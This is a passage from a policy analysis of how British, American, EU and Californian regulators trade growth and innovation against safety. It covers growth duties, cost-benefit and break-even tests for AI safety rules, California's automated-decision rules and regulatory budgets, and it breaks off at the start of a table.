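Alternative drafts of a rule rarely protect people equally well, so regulators sometimes have to choose between more growth and more protection. The FCA faced this choice in July 2024, when it relaxed its rules for companies that list their shares in London. These companies no longer need shareholders to approve some large deals. The FCA acknowledged that the change would allow more risk, and argued that the economy needed this to grow.

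The FCA can accept less consumer protection for the sake of growth, even though its growth objective is secondary. Its consumer protection objective is to secure "an appropriate degree of protection", and the FCA decides what is appropriate. If it concludes that investors can reasonably look after themselves a little more, it can reduce protection and still formally meet that objective. The ranking of objectives has no effect on this trade-off because it takes place within the primary objective. An AI regulator with a primary objective of "appropriate" safety would have the same freedom.

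The PRA made a similar choice in January 2025, when it postponed its version of Basel 3.1, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold, by a year to January 2027. It was unclear what the United States would do, and British banks could have been at a disadvantage if Britain had gone first. The requirement to align with international standards didn't prevent the delay, since a regulator that applies a standard late can still claim to be following it.

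The new objective may not have influenced either decision, since the FCA was already under heavy political pressure over the London stock market and the old regulators also delayed rules. But both decisions show that growth can affect rules when a regulator does more than add a paragraph about it at the end.

In June 2025, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee nonetheless published a critical report on the objective, *Growing pains: clarity and culture change required*. The committee concluded that the regulators' aversion to risk and their slow, uncertain procedures were holding back the industry that the objective was meant to help. Baroness Noakes presented the report for debate in the Lords in March 2026, according to Hansard's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026).

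The objective had been in force for less than two years when the committee reported, which is little time to change how thousands of officials think. Financial companies also have an interest in telling a committee that their regulators are too cautious. But the word "culture" in the report's title points to a real limit on what statutes can do. A new line in the Act gives an authorisation team that fears blame no reason to stop asking for more documents.

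The government seems to agree that the objective hasn't been enough. In May 2026 it announced an Enhancing Financial Services Bill, saying that growth in the sector had slowed in recent years.

### The data protection regulator's duty on innovation

Much of what AI developers do in Britain involves personal data, because they train models on text and images about real people and then sell the models to employers, banks and hospitals. The Information Commissioner regulates the use of this data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added sections to the Data Protection Act 2018 that give the Commissioner a principal objective and a list of things to consider. These sections have been in force since 20 August 2025.

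The Commissioner's principal objective is "to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data" and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. The Commissioner must also have regard to "the desirability of promoting innovation" and "the desirability of promoting competition", along with fighting crime, safeguarding public and national security, and the fact that children may understand the risks less well than adults.

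The duty is mild because innovation is one of several items, and the Commissioner has to consider an item only if it appears relevant in the circumstances. The Commissioner was also already subject to the Growth Duty, and the guidance on that duty treats innovation as a driver of growth, so the change adds less than it seems to. But the Commissioner can now consider innovation without having to argue that it will grow the economy. That could matter for a small research project that might help patients but will never make much money.

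Companies' interests may have more influence through the principal objective. In deciding what level of protection is appropriate, the Commissioner must have regard to the interests of "data subjects, controllers and others". Controllers are the organisations that decide how to use the data, so an AI company training a model counts as one. The Commissioner therefore considers its interests before reaching the list that mentions innovation. As with the FCA, the word "appropriate" leaves room for a trade-off that isn't visible in the ranking of the duties.

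If a company wanted to train a diagnostic model on millions of patient records without asking each patient, the Commissioner could now count faster diagnosis and a new competitor among the reasons for interpreting the law generously. But the Commissioner still can't permit what the legislation forbids, because a have-regard duty affects only decisions the law leaves open, such as what guidance to write, which complaints to pursue first and how large a fine to impose.

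An earlier data bill, which fell when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election, would also have let ministers set out strategic priorities for the Commissioner to consider. The government left that power out of the 2025 Act. A year later it proposed something similar for other regulators.

### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The UK government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the May 2026 King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. The government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) describe two main parts. One would allow regulatory sandboxes across the whole economy, and the other would strengthen the Growth Duty for a list of leading regulators, including Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces safety at work.

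These regulators would receive "a clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth". Ministers could issue strategic steers defining what growth means for each kind of regulator, including how enabling innovation contributes to it. Regulators would have to report on what they had done. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (July 2026) describes the new duty as "a clearer legal obligation" to actively support growth alongside regulators' core responsibilities.

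These descriptions don't make clear how strong the duty would be. The briefing notes say that regulators will prioritise growth, but also that they "must continue to prioritise their core duties", and a regulator can't put both first when they conflict.

The Bill could make growth a secondary objective, make it equal to safety, or restate the have-regard duty in firmer language. Only equal status would let a regulator openly accept more danger in exchange for growth. The promise not to undermine core functions, "e.g. on safety or the environment", and the word "actively" both suggest a secondary objective. This reading is based on briefing documents, and the actual clause could differ.

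Ministers currently issue a single set of guidance for all the regulators under the Growth Duty, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve it. The UK government plans to replace this "one-size-fits-all guidance" with steers for individual sectors, which may matter more than the duty itself. The change would be an improvement in one respect, since growth means different things to a wildlife agency and a telecoms regulator. But it would also give one minister more influence over one regulator. The government's descriptions leave open whether Parliament would have to approve each steer, and without that check a steer could change with every reshuffle.

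Ministers have already begun to do something similar without new powers, by agreeing Growth Goals with regulators that set out what each should contribute. The goals for AI are fairly modest. The HSE will publish guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, robots and autonomous systems. Ofgem will speed up electricity connections for strategically important projects such as data centres, and the Environment Agency will simplify its rules for back-up power at the same sites.

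Clearer guidance from the HSE does not reduce safety and might improve it, because a factory owner who understands the rules is more likely to follow them. The back-up power goal carries more risk. Data centres typically use diesel generators for back-up power, and the rules exist partly to limit the air pollution these cause nearby. Simplifying the rules could mean a shorter form or more pollution. Because the goal mentions only speed and capacity, meeting it would not show which had happened.

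The government's evidence that the AI sector needs the Bill is mixed. In the briefing notes, it reports that only about one in five businesses think regulators support innovation or understand their business well enough to give tailored advice, and that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups are considering moving abroad because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints". The second figure doesn't separate regulation from a shortage of investment, which a growth duty would not address.

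The evidence from medicine is better. Over the past year, nearly 750,000 patients' scans went unreported for more than four weeks, up 31% on the year before. Demand for scans is growing by about 7% a year and the number of radiologists by less than 4%. Each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around a tenth, so AI that reads scans well could save lives. But these are health benefits, so the medicines and devices regulator can weigh them under a mandate that mentions only patients, as the FDA can.

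The Bill doesn't appear to have reached Parliament. In July the government was still calling it "upcoming", and there was no sign of its introduction by early December 2026. The plan for the Bill has survived a change of prime minister. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (7 September 2026), the new chancellor, John Healey, promised that this Bill would provide the sandbox powers and that they would be ready to use next year. The announcement doesn't mention the stronger Growth Duty.

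Luke Murphy, a backbench MP, had already proposed a simpler version. His Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill had its first reading in March 2025 and, according to Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill 2024-26*, lapsed at the end of the session.

| Duty | Regulators | What they must do about growth or innovation | What protects safety or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Duty (in force since 2017) | 61 regulators, including the HSE and Ofcom | Have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth | Guidance against pursuing growth "at the expense of necessary protections" |
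| Secondary objective (2023) | FCA and PRA | Facilitate competitiveness and growth, so far as reasonably possible | Main objectives rank higher |
| Data protection duty (2025) | Information Commissioner | Have regard to innovation and competition, where relevant | Principal objective of "appropriate" protection |
| Regulating for Growth Bill (announced 2026) | A list that includes the HSE, the Environment Agency and Natural England | "Prioritise" growth, with ministers defining what it means | A promise not to undermine core functions |

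### Do growth duties weaken protection?

The sharpest objection is to the HSE's inclusion on the list. Labour MP Lee Barron (2026), in *We cannot go backwards on health and safety*, argues that a duty to prioritise growth would distract the HSE from its purpose of preventing deaths and injuries at work. The government wants to reduce "unnecessary risk aversion", but Barron replies that the HSE exists to take account of risks and limit them. He thinks growth is a job for MPs and ministers. He also argues that safe workplaces are more productive, so the Bill is wrong to set safety against growth.

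Barron points out that fatal injuries at work have fallen by about 85% since the early 1970s, shortly before Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act surely caused some of that fall, but Britain also lost most of its mines and much of its heavy industry over the same period. The figure can't show how much a growth duty on the Health and Safety Executive would have changed the outcome.

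His other figure may be more relevant. The Hazards Campaign, a workplace safety group, estimates that work causes 50,000 deaths a year in Britain, counting illness, travel and suicides due to pressure at work. This is a campaigners' estimate with a very broad definition, but if it is even roughly right, most of the victims die slowly or out of sight, often years after the exposure that killed them. A regulator under pressure to help growth would find it much easier to relax rules on these harms than rules on machines that crush people, because nobody would notice the effects for a long time. The blame argument for innovation duties depends on safety regulators seeing the victims of their mistakes, and here they often don't.

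The distraction argument also has some force, because inspectors who help write growth reports have less time for inspections. How much this matters depends on the size of the reports, which the government hasn't settled.

Barron is less convincing when he treats the Bill as deregulation for its own sake. The government insists that the Bill "is not about deregulation" and that regulators will keep their operational independence. The existing Growth Duty also already applies to the HSE. If "prioritise" has its normal meaning, Barron is right to worry that the new wording would let growth outweigh safety in a close case, but the change is much smaller if the promise about core functions takes precedence.

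### Do they achieve anything?

Other critics think growth duties have too little effect to be dangerous. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Time is money* (2026), based on 124 written submissions and evidence from 29 witnesses, refers to the "limited impact" of the existing Growth Duty. The committee attributed regulators' caution to their primary duties on safety and consumer protection and to the lopsided blame that McLean had described, neither of which the Growth Duty changes. The government's own case for the Bill supports the committee's view. In 2026 it wants regulators to "prioritise growth more clearly than they do today", and much the same complaint led to the Growth Duty.

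Some regulators have so many duties that adding one makes little difference, because officials can always find a duty that supports the decision they were already going to make. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* reports that a count of Natural England's duties was abandoned at 400. It was written by someone who spent three years developing proposals for a more ambitious Regulators Bill, and it expresses doubt that a stronger growth duty would change much.

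Regulators that take growth seriously also have to work out what to do about it, and a safety regulator can't be expected to know how a given rule affects growth if economists can't tell. Dan Elliott of Frontier Economics told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the evidence connecting regulation with growth was "pretty slim", except where regulation corrects a market failure. Julia Black, a law professor at Oxford, reminded the committee that regulation often exists to make companies do things they wouldn't otherwise do.

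Businesses mostly asked the committee for faster decisions. Delay raises the cost of borrowing, and some companies said it had led them to launch products abroad. Regulators can often decide faster without lowering their standards, by hiring more staff or publishing clearer timetables, so this kind of growth needs no trade-off and no new duty. The committee was wary of the government's idea of letting companies pay for faster decisions. Large AI companies could easily afford to, and small ones might be left waiting.

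In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), Kingman, a former Treasury official, and Vadera, a former business minister, trace the problem to ministers, who they say are under constant pressure to regulate and don't pay for the results out of their departments' budgets. The number of British regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000. A growth duty on regulators does not reduce the pressure on ministers. Kingman and Vadera's proposals include fewer duties for each regulator and a statutory UK Innovation Office to help new business models get past existing rules. Sachs and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for American medicines, in which other agencies would promote innovation and the FDA would judge drugs.

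The two sets of objections conflict less than they appear to. The evidence of limited impact concerns the existing Growth Duty, which only asks regulators to consider growth, while Barron fears a stronger duty that nobody has yet tried on a safety regulator. The closest British precedent is the financial regulators' secondary objective, and the FCA's listing rules suggest that such an objective can accompany a real increase in the risk a regulator accepts. But investors risk money, and many of them chose to invest, whereas a warehouse worker who has to share the floor with a new robot risks injury or death and has much less choice.

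The Lords committee considers decisions about which risks people should bear, and who should bear them, "fundamentally political". It wants ministers to tell regulators how to rank conflicting objectives, and to defend the regulators publicly if they accept more risk on ministers' instructions. The National Audit Office has also found that the departments leading the reforms aren't helping others to spell out how much risk they will tolerate.

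The government could use the steers in the Bill to tell regulators what injuries are acceptable, but it has described them as a way to define growth, which would not give regulators that guidance.

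## Cost-benefit tests for AI safety rules

A regulator with a duty to consider growth must judge how much safety a given amount of growth is worth. A cost-benefit test instead requires it to express both in money. This was easy for the hypothetical 90-day testing rule because all its costs and benefits fell in one year and the harm had a stated monetary value. Real rules are harder to assess because they cost money now and prevent harm later, some of that harm is death, and the worst AI disasters people worry about have never happened.

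### From a rule to a number

The analyst starts with a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule, and counts only differences from it. If AI developers would pay outside testers anyway, a rule requiring them to do so adds little cost and prevents little harm. An analyst can cheat by counting costs as if companies already do what the rule requires and benefits as if they don't.

The direct costs of a safety rule are mostly fees and staff time, which the analyst estimates by multiplying hours by wages. Indirect costs, such as products that arrive late or never, can be larger but are much harder to measure, so many analyses only describe them.

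The avoided harm is the number of harmful events expected without the rule, times the share the rule would prevent, times the loss from each. If faulty diagnostic software kills 50 patients a year and a testing rule would prevent a fifth of those deaths, the rule would save ten lives a year. The analyst then needs to assign those lives a monetary value.

Cost-benefit tests usually price a prevented death at the value of a statistical life. Economists infer this value from surveys of what people would pay for small reductions in risk and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies have used values of around $13 million in recent years and British departments a little over £2 million, so the same rule could pass a cost-benefit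 test in the United States and fail one in Britain. Economists did not derive these values from catastrophes, and it is doubtful that a million deaths in one disaster are just a million times as bad as one.

The last step is discounting. Money invested today grows, so analysts count a future benefit for less than a present one. At a discount rate of r, a benefit t years away keeps 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its value. Adding up every year of the rule's life gives its net present value (NPV):

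NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, … T

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and T is the last year the analyst counts. A rule passes the test if its NPV is positive.

| Harm avoided in | 2% rate | 3.5% rate | 7% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 20 years | 67% | 50% | 26% |
| 50 years | 37% | 18% | 3% |

A hypothetical rule costs $400 million today and prevents $1 billion of harm in 20 years. At a 3.5% annual discount rate, preventing that harm is worth $503 million today, so the rule passes by about $100 million. At 7%, it is worth $258 million, so the rule fails by about $140 million.

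The discount rate matters a great deal for slow harms, such as the effect of chatbots on how children learn, but much less for dangers that are close. For somebody who expects dangerous AI models within three years, discounting removes only a tenth to a fifth of the benefit. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising policy, has long used 3.5% for most effects but 1.5% for health and life. At the lower rate, avoiding a death 20 years from now keeps 74% of its value.

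### When nobody knows the probability

For a disaster that may never happen, the avoided harm is the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. If nobody can estimate that reduction, the analyst can use break-even analysis to calculate how large it would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. If a rule costs C a year and the disaster would cost L, the rule must cut the yearly probability by at least C/L to break even.

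An AI testing rule that costs $400 million a year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.04 percentage points. If the disaster would cost only $10 billion, the rule would have to cut the chance by 4 percentage points.

| Loss from the disaster | Cut needed in the yearly chance | Chance needed beforehand, if the rule halves it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 4 points | 8%, or once in about 12 years |
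| $100 billion | 0.4 points | 0.8%, or once in 125 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.04 points | 0.08%, or once in 1,250 years |
| $10 trillion | 0.004 points | 0.008%, or once in 12,500 years |

American officials estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, caused about $10 billion in damage. One attack of that size in roughly a decade is weak evidence, but it suggests a yearly chance near 10%. To justify its cost, a testing rule aimed only at such attacks would have to prevent about two in five of them, which is a demanding standard for a test.

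Analysts can estimate the risk of car crashes from thousands of past crashes, but they have no such record for AI disasters. Developers also replace their models within months, so an estimate of one model's danger soon goes out of date. Hackers and terrorists change their methods when defences improve. The break-even formula also depends on the reduction in risk, so even someone certain that the danger is 1% a year must work out how much of it a 30-day test would remove.

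Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

An analyst can respond by asking only whether the break-even figure is plausible. People who disagree about how large the danger is may still agree that a test cuts it by more than 0.04 percentage points. The US Department of Homeland Security has long used this method for rules against terrorism. The analyst can also subtract the rule's everyday benefits from its cost first. If the testing rule prevents $150 million of ordinary fraud each year, only $250 million of its cost is left to justify, and the cut needed for a $1 trillion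 disaster falls to 0.025 percentage points.

Analysts also repeat the calculation under several scenarios or ask panels of experts for ranges of estimates. These approaches show the uncertainty but don't reduce it. Estimates of the loss can also be poor. Many of the headline figures for cybercrime come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in large numbers.

Break-even analysis can also justify almost any rule when the possible harm is large enough. Valuing all 340 million Americans at $13 million each makes the loss from their deaths about $4.4 quadrillion. A $400 million rule then breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that loss by one in 11 million, and nobody can show that a rule lacks an effect that small. It is equally hard to show that the rule doesn't raise the risk, since slowing careful developers might give careless ones the lead. When the break-even figure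 is tiny, regulators therefore need to explain *how* the rule would reduce the danger. The analysis also doesn't help them choose between a 30-day test and a 90-day one when both meet the break-even threshold.

### Who requires the test

In the United States, presidents have imposed cost-benefit tests by executive order. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget. For the largest rules, typically those with an effect of $100 million or more a year, the agency must measure costs and benefits as far as it can and compare alternatives. An agency should adopt a rule only if the benefits "justify" the costs, a looser standard than "exceed" that leaves room for things like privacy that have no obvious price. In February 2025,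 President Trump extended OIRA's review to independent agencies, so an independent AI commission would also face it.

OMB's instructions for cost-benefit analysis are in Circular A-4, which the Biden administration revised in November 2023. According to the National Law Review, the revision replaced the 2003 version's discount rates of 3% and 7% with a default of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects far in the next century. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other final rules from January 2025. On Trump's orders, OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* argues that experts widely support the 2% rate and that it favours policies that protect future generations. Restoring the old rates cut the present value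 of avoiding a harm 20 years from now from 67% of its undiscounted value to 55% at the 3% rate, or 26% at the 7% rate.

Repealing a rule takes less analysis than making one. In October 2025, OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* let agencies simplify their compliance with several orders on rule-making when they deregulate, on the grounds that presidents wrote those orders with new regulation in mind. The memo also set a presumptive 28-day limit for reviewing such actions and, though it lacks the force of law, will probably carry weight in practice, according to a National Law Review summary. A future president could therefore repeal an AI testing rule faster, and with less paperwork, than an agency could write it. This difference is hard to defend on economic grounds, because the harm that returns after a repeal is as real as the harm a new rule prevents.

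The cost-benefit test strongly constrains agencies because OIRA can send a rule back. Companies can't sue under the executive order itself, but they can challenge a poor analysis by other legal routes. The test generally doesn't apply to voluntary arrangements, such as the 2026 scheme for examining advanced models, because they aren't rules.

British departments prepare impact assessments for significant new regulations, using the Green Book's methods, and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee reviews the evidence. Ministers can go ahead despite a bad review. By statute, the FCA and PRA must normally publish a cost-benefit analysis with draft rules, and Ofcom must assess the impact of its important proposals. But these requirements apply to new regulation, so the government's decision not to require tests of advanced AI models needed no impact assessment, even though leaving the models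 alone also has costs.

The European Commission assesses the impact of its major proposals, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the drafts. The Board rejected the first assessment for the AI Act in December 2020 and passed a revised one, with reservations, in March 2021. The Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. The Commission described most of the benefits, such as protection from discrimination, without quantifying them. No EU law required the total benefits to exceed the costs. The Commission's estimates leave out the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models because the European Parliament and the member governments developed those in later negotiations.

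### What American statutes allow

An AI agency's freedom to weigh cost would depend on its statute, because an act of Congress overrides a president's order. Some statutes forbid weighing cost. In *Whitman*, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act bars regulators from considering cost when they set air-quality limits.

Other statutes allow regulators to weigh costs against benefits. The Clean Water Act requires the EPA to mandate the "best technology available" for minimising the environmental damage from power plants' cooling-water intakes, which trap and kill fish. In *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could compare costs with benefits when applying this standard, though the Act doesn't require it to. The Court deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear law, but it abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, so judges would now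 decide for themselves what a vague AI statute permits.

Justice John Paul Stevens noted in his dissent that the EPA put the benefits at $735 million when it tried to value all the aquatic life it would save. The figure fell to $83 million when the agency gave a value of zero to the 98.2% of fish that nobody catches for sale or sport. AI rules face the same problem, because many of the harms they address, such as an unfair rejection by hiring software, have no market price.

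Still other statutes require an agency to weigh cost. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court read a law on power plants' toxic emissions this way. The EPA expected its rule to cost $9.6 billion a year and could price the direct benefits at only $4 million to $6 million. But the equipment plants needed to comply would also have removed other pollution, a benefit the EPA valued at $37 billion to $90 billion. The Court didn't decide whether such side benefits count. An AI agency could face the same question if a rule against catastrophic misuse also reduced everyday fraud, because the reduction in fraud might be the only benefit it could put a dollar value on.

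### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. In 2024 it proposed rules that mainly covered yearly cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments, and "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people. A job applicant, for example, would learn that an employer used such software and could often opt out of it.

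California requires an economic assessment of any rule with an impact above $50 million in a year, including the rule's effect on incentives to innovate. Agencies must give figures for costs on the state's form for these rules, but they are only encouraged to put a dollar value on benefits.

In August 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency's economists estimated the direct cost to 52,326 businesses at $3.5 billion in the first year (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*). The agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) attributes $2 billion of this to the audits and $835 million to the automated-decision rules.

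The only benefit they priced was a reduction in cybercrime, which they calculated as follows:

1. They took Californians' reported losses from seven kinds of cybercrime between 2016 and 2023, using complaints to the FBI.
2. They projected those losses forward, to $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036.
3. They multiplied by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware gang's victims reported the crime.
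4. They assumed that the audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6% of the total. This figure came from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost organisations with poor legal compliance 12.6% more than average.

The estimated benefit was $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. The analysis included the costs of the automated-decision rules, the part of the package closest to AI, but not their benefits, for lack of data to value them.

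*Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024) identifies a serious mistake in the projected losses. Genest and Williams were consultants for the California Chamber of Commerce, which represents the businesses that would have had to pay. They found that the economists had divided the total growth in losses by the number of years and then compounded the result. The clearest case is company data breaches, where losses rose to about 6.3 times their starting level between 2016 and 2023. The economists calculated growth of 66% a year, which would have produced a 35-fold rise over those seven years. The correct rate is 30%. Correcting the growth rates reduces the projected losses for 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

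The consultants had a clear stake in the answer, but the arithmetic is easy to check and they are right. Under the economists' other assumptions, the benefit in 2036 falls from $66.3 billion to about $5.8 billion, still well above the rules' average annual cost of about $1 billion. Also removing the fivefold multiplier, which is based on a single ransomware gang, lowers the benefit to about $1.2 billion, and the package only roughly breaks even by then.

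Genest and Williams also thought the cost estimate was too low. It left out companies based in other states and the ongoing cost of keeping a human alternative for everyone who opts out. They complained that the economists assumed businesses would hardly change their behaviour when estimating the cost of risk assessments, but assumed they would change it a lot when estimating the benefits. Genest and Williams's own claims about lost innovation are much shakier. They started from a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7%, applied it to California to get $400 billion a year by 2036, and warned that discouraging even a small fraction of this would cost tens of billions. They offered no evidence of how much of it the rules would discourage.

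The California Department of Finance (2024), the state's official reviewer, missed the compounding error. In September 2024 it said that it generally agreed with the method, but it rightly asked why privacy rules would raise investment in the state by $257 billion. The inflated estimate of savings from reduced cybercrime was driving that result.

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules in May 2025. LAist reported that business groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom had said the rules would be expensive and might stifle innovation, and that the legislature should handle AI. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes. The original rules covered software that substantially helped a person decide, while the final ones apply only where it replaces human judgement or nearly does. The agency removed insurance and criminal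 justice from the list of significant decisions, and cut separate provisions on profiling for advertising and on training AI. It also dropped a duty to evaluate some systems for accuracy and discrimination before relying on them, though businesses that use certain exceptions to the opt-out must still have a system that works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that the new definition left out many harmful uses, and wanted the rules to also cover software that "assists" people. The agency did close one loophole by not counting a manager who simply approves whatever the software suggests as human involvement. To count, a reviewer must understand the output, look at other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

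| | First estimate (2024) | Final estimate (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost of the automated-decision rules | $835 million | $143 million |
| Cost of the whole package over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefits of the whole package over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Benefits of the automated-decision rules | No estimate | No estimate |

The agency relied on its own "knowledge and expertise" to estimate that only a tenth of the 52,326 businesses would still have to follow the automated-decision rules. But it weakened the package by less than the fall in the total cost suggests. Part of the saving came from a new baseline, in which the agency assumed that every business already used a recognised security framework, as existing law implied it should. That cut the estimated cost of the audits without changing what an auditor has to do.

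The rise in benefits is stranger, since weaker rules should not prevent more crime. The California Privacy Protection Agency attributed it to crime prevention that grows over time, but its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* shows that the ten years counted had moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. At about 66% annual growth, one more year raises a final-year benefit of $66.3 billion to roughly $110 billion. The agency's new final-year figure was $111 billion, so it seems to have kept the growth rate that the consultants had corrected.

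The agency's comparison with alternatives was also flawed. The final form lists a cost of $7.8 billion for a less strict version of the rules, more than the $4.8 billion for the rules the agency adopted. It lists benefits of $186 billion for a stricter version, exactly the first estimate for the original proposal. The agency had apparently revised its figures for the chosen rules but not for the alternatives, so the two sets of figures can't be meaningfully compared.

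The board adopted the rules in July 2025. IAPP reported that the agency's director, Tom Kemp, presented the lower cost and higher benefits together. The original package had also passed the test, with $186 billion in benefits against $9.7 billion in costs, but the board still cut it back. Opponents could cite the cost of the automated-decision rules, while the agency had no estimate of their benefits. On paper, cutting those rules therefore saved about $690 million in the first year and lost no benefits.

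### Budgets that count only costs

Benefit estimates can shrink by a factor of more than 50 under scrutiny, which is a good reason to leave them out. A regulatory budget does this by capping the total cost of rules, so a regulator that wants a new one must find savings elsewhere.

President Trump's January 2025 Executive Order 14192 tells agencies to identify at least ten existing rules or guidance documents for removal for every new one. It also required the total cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year to be "significantly less than zero", as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) notes. Agencies still have to analyse the benefits of large rules under an older order, but those benefits don't count towards the new order's cost limits.

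Suppose an agency adopts an AI test that costs companies $400 million a year and prevents $600 million of harm. To stay within its limit on compliance costs, the agency repeals a rule that costs $400 million and prevents $900 million of harm. Total compliance costs stay the same, but the public is $300 million a year worse off.

Supporters of budgets would reply that a sensible agency repeals its worst rules first, and that without a cap nobody reviews old rules. That is a fair point for an agency that has bad rules to repeal, but a new AI regulator would have no old rules to trade. The order (Federal Register, 2025) does allow for emergency waivers and savings from other agencies, but each would need OMB's cooperation. It also exempts national security rules, so an agency might find it easier to require tests for hacking or weapons risks than for biased hiring software, regardless of which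 does more harm.

Estimates of how tightly the regulatory budget constrains agencies differ by source. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions against five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1, with savings of $211.8 billion. Only 218 of the 646 changed the federal rulebook. The rest included changes to guidance and policies, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center asks how much of the total was "simply housekeeping and pruning". For the first half of 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counted 59 significant deregulatory rules and 28 regulatory ones, or about two to one. The institute campaigns for deregulation, so it has no reason to understate the cuts. *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* (2026), also from the institute, says that the administration has begun to talk about cost savings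 instead of the ten-for-one ratio.

Reported savings from deregulation have grown. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank, counted $1.1 trillion in savings from deregulatory rules in 2026, against $45.9 billion in new costs. In July the administration announced plans to remove or change 702 rules and save $1.5 trillion, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save* (Revell, 2026). Law professor Dan Farber calls the EPA's claimed savings "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, and argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they repeal. Agencies have little reason to look for those benefits if they get credit only for cutting costs.

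Britain's target is narrower, covering only the administrative cost of regulation to business. The government has promised to cut this by 25% by the end of this Parliament, which it values at £5.6 billion a year. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) explains that administrative costs are the costs of demonstrating compliance. For a landlord who has to meet an energy standard, they include the price of the certificate but not of the insulation. The government has published £1.5 billion of savings, before subtracting new costs, and admits that it is off track.

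This definition is awkward for AI safety. Compulsory outside tests and the reports that go with them look more like the certificate than the insulation, because their purpose is to show that a model is safe. The cost of fixing a dangerous model would fall outside the target. A government trying to meet the target would therefore have more reason to avoid testing and reporting rules than rules that demand expensive design changes, even though a regulator may need the tests to find out which changes matter.

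The National Audit Office warned that costs outside the target could cancel the savings. It gave the example of energy-efficiency reforms for homes, which the government expected in 2021 to cost business £4 billion over ten years and bring society £4.5 billion in benefits over 70 years. Similar exclusions may have damaged the credibility of an earlier target. But the government estimates that Britain saved £10 billion this way between 2010 and 2015, with ten changes producing over 90% of the saving.

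Kingman and Vadera want to close the gap by also capping policy costs, the costs of doing what a rule requires. They propose that the government publish a baseline of all regulatory costs within a year and hold the total at or below its July 2024 level for the rest of this Parliament. Savings from old rules would have to offset the cost of every new one, including those ministers have introduced since that date.

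Under this cap, the hypothetical 90-day AI test would need £200 million of offsetting savings, even though it prevents £300 million of harm. The savings needn't come from AI companies, so ministers could offset the test by simplifying planning or tax forms. That would improve on the ten-for-one order, under which each agency must start by looking for its own offsets. But the cap would still ignore benefits, so ministers who had run out of savings would have to refuse this test just as they would one that cost the same and prevented no harm.

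Their proposal to review rules after they take effect would be more useful for AI safety, because it would check whether the rules work. Departments would review major measures within five years, and after ten years there would be a decision on whether to keep the most expensive ones. These intervals are far too long for AI. A testing rule written for the models of 2026 might not be reviewed until 2031.

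## Innovation aims written into AI laws

Cost-benefit tests and budgets apply to all of a regulator's rules, but a legislature can also weigh safety against innovation in the AI law itself. It usually does so in a purpose clause, which opens the law and lists its aims. Most of the AI laws below name innovation, development or competitiveness among their aims. These aims look similar across countries, but the duties that come with them differ.

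| Law | Stated aims | Main safety duties | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
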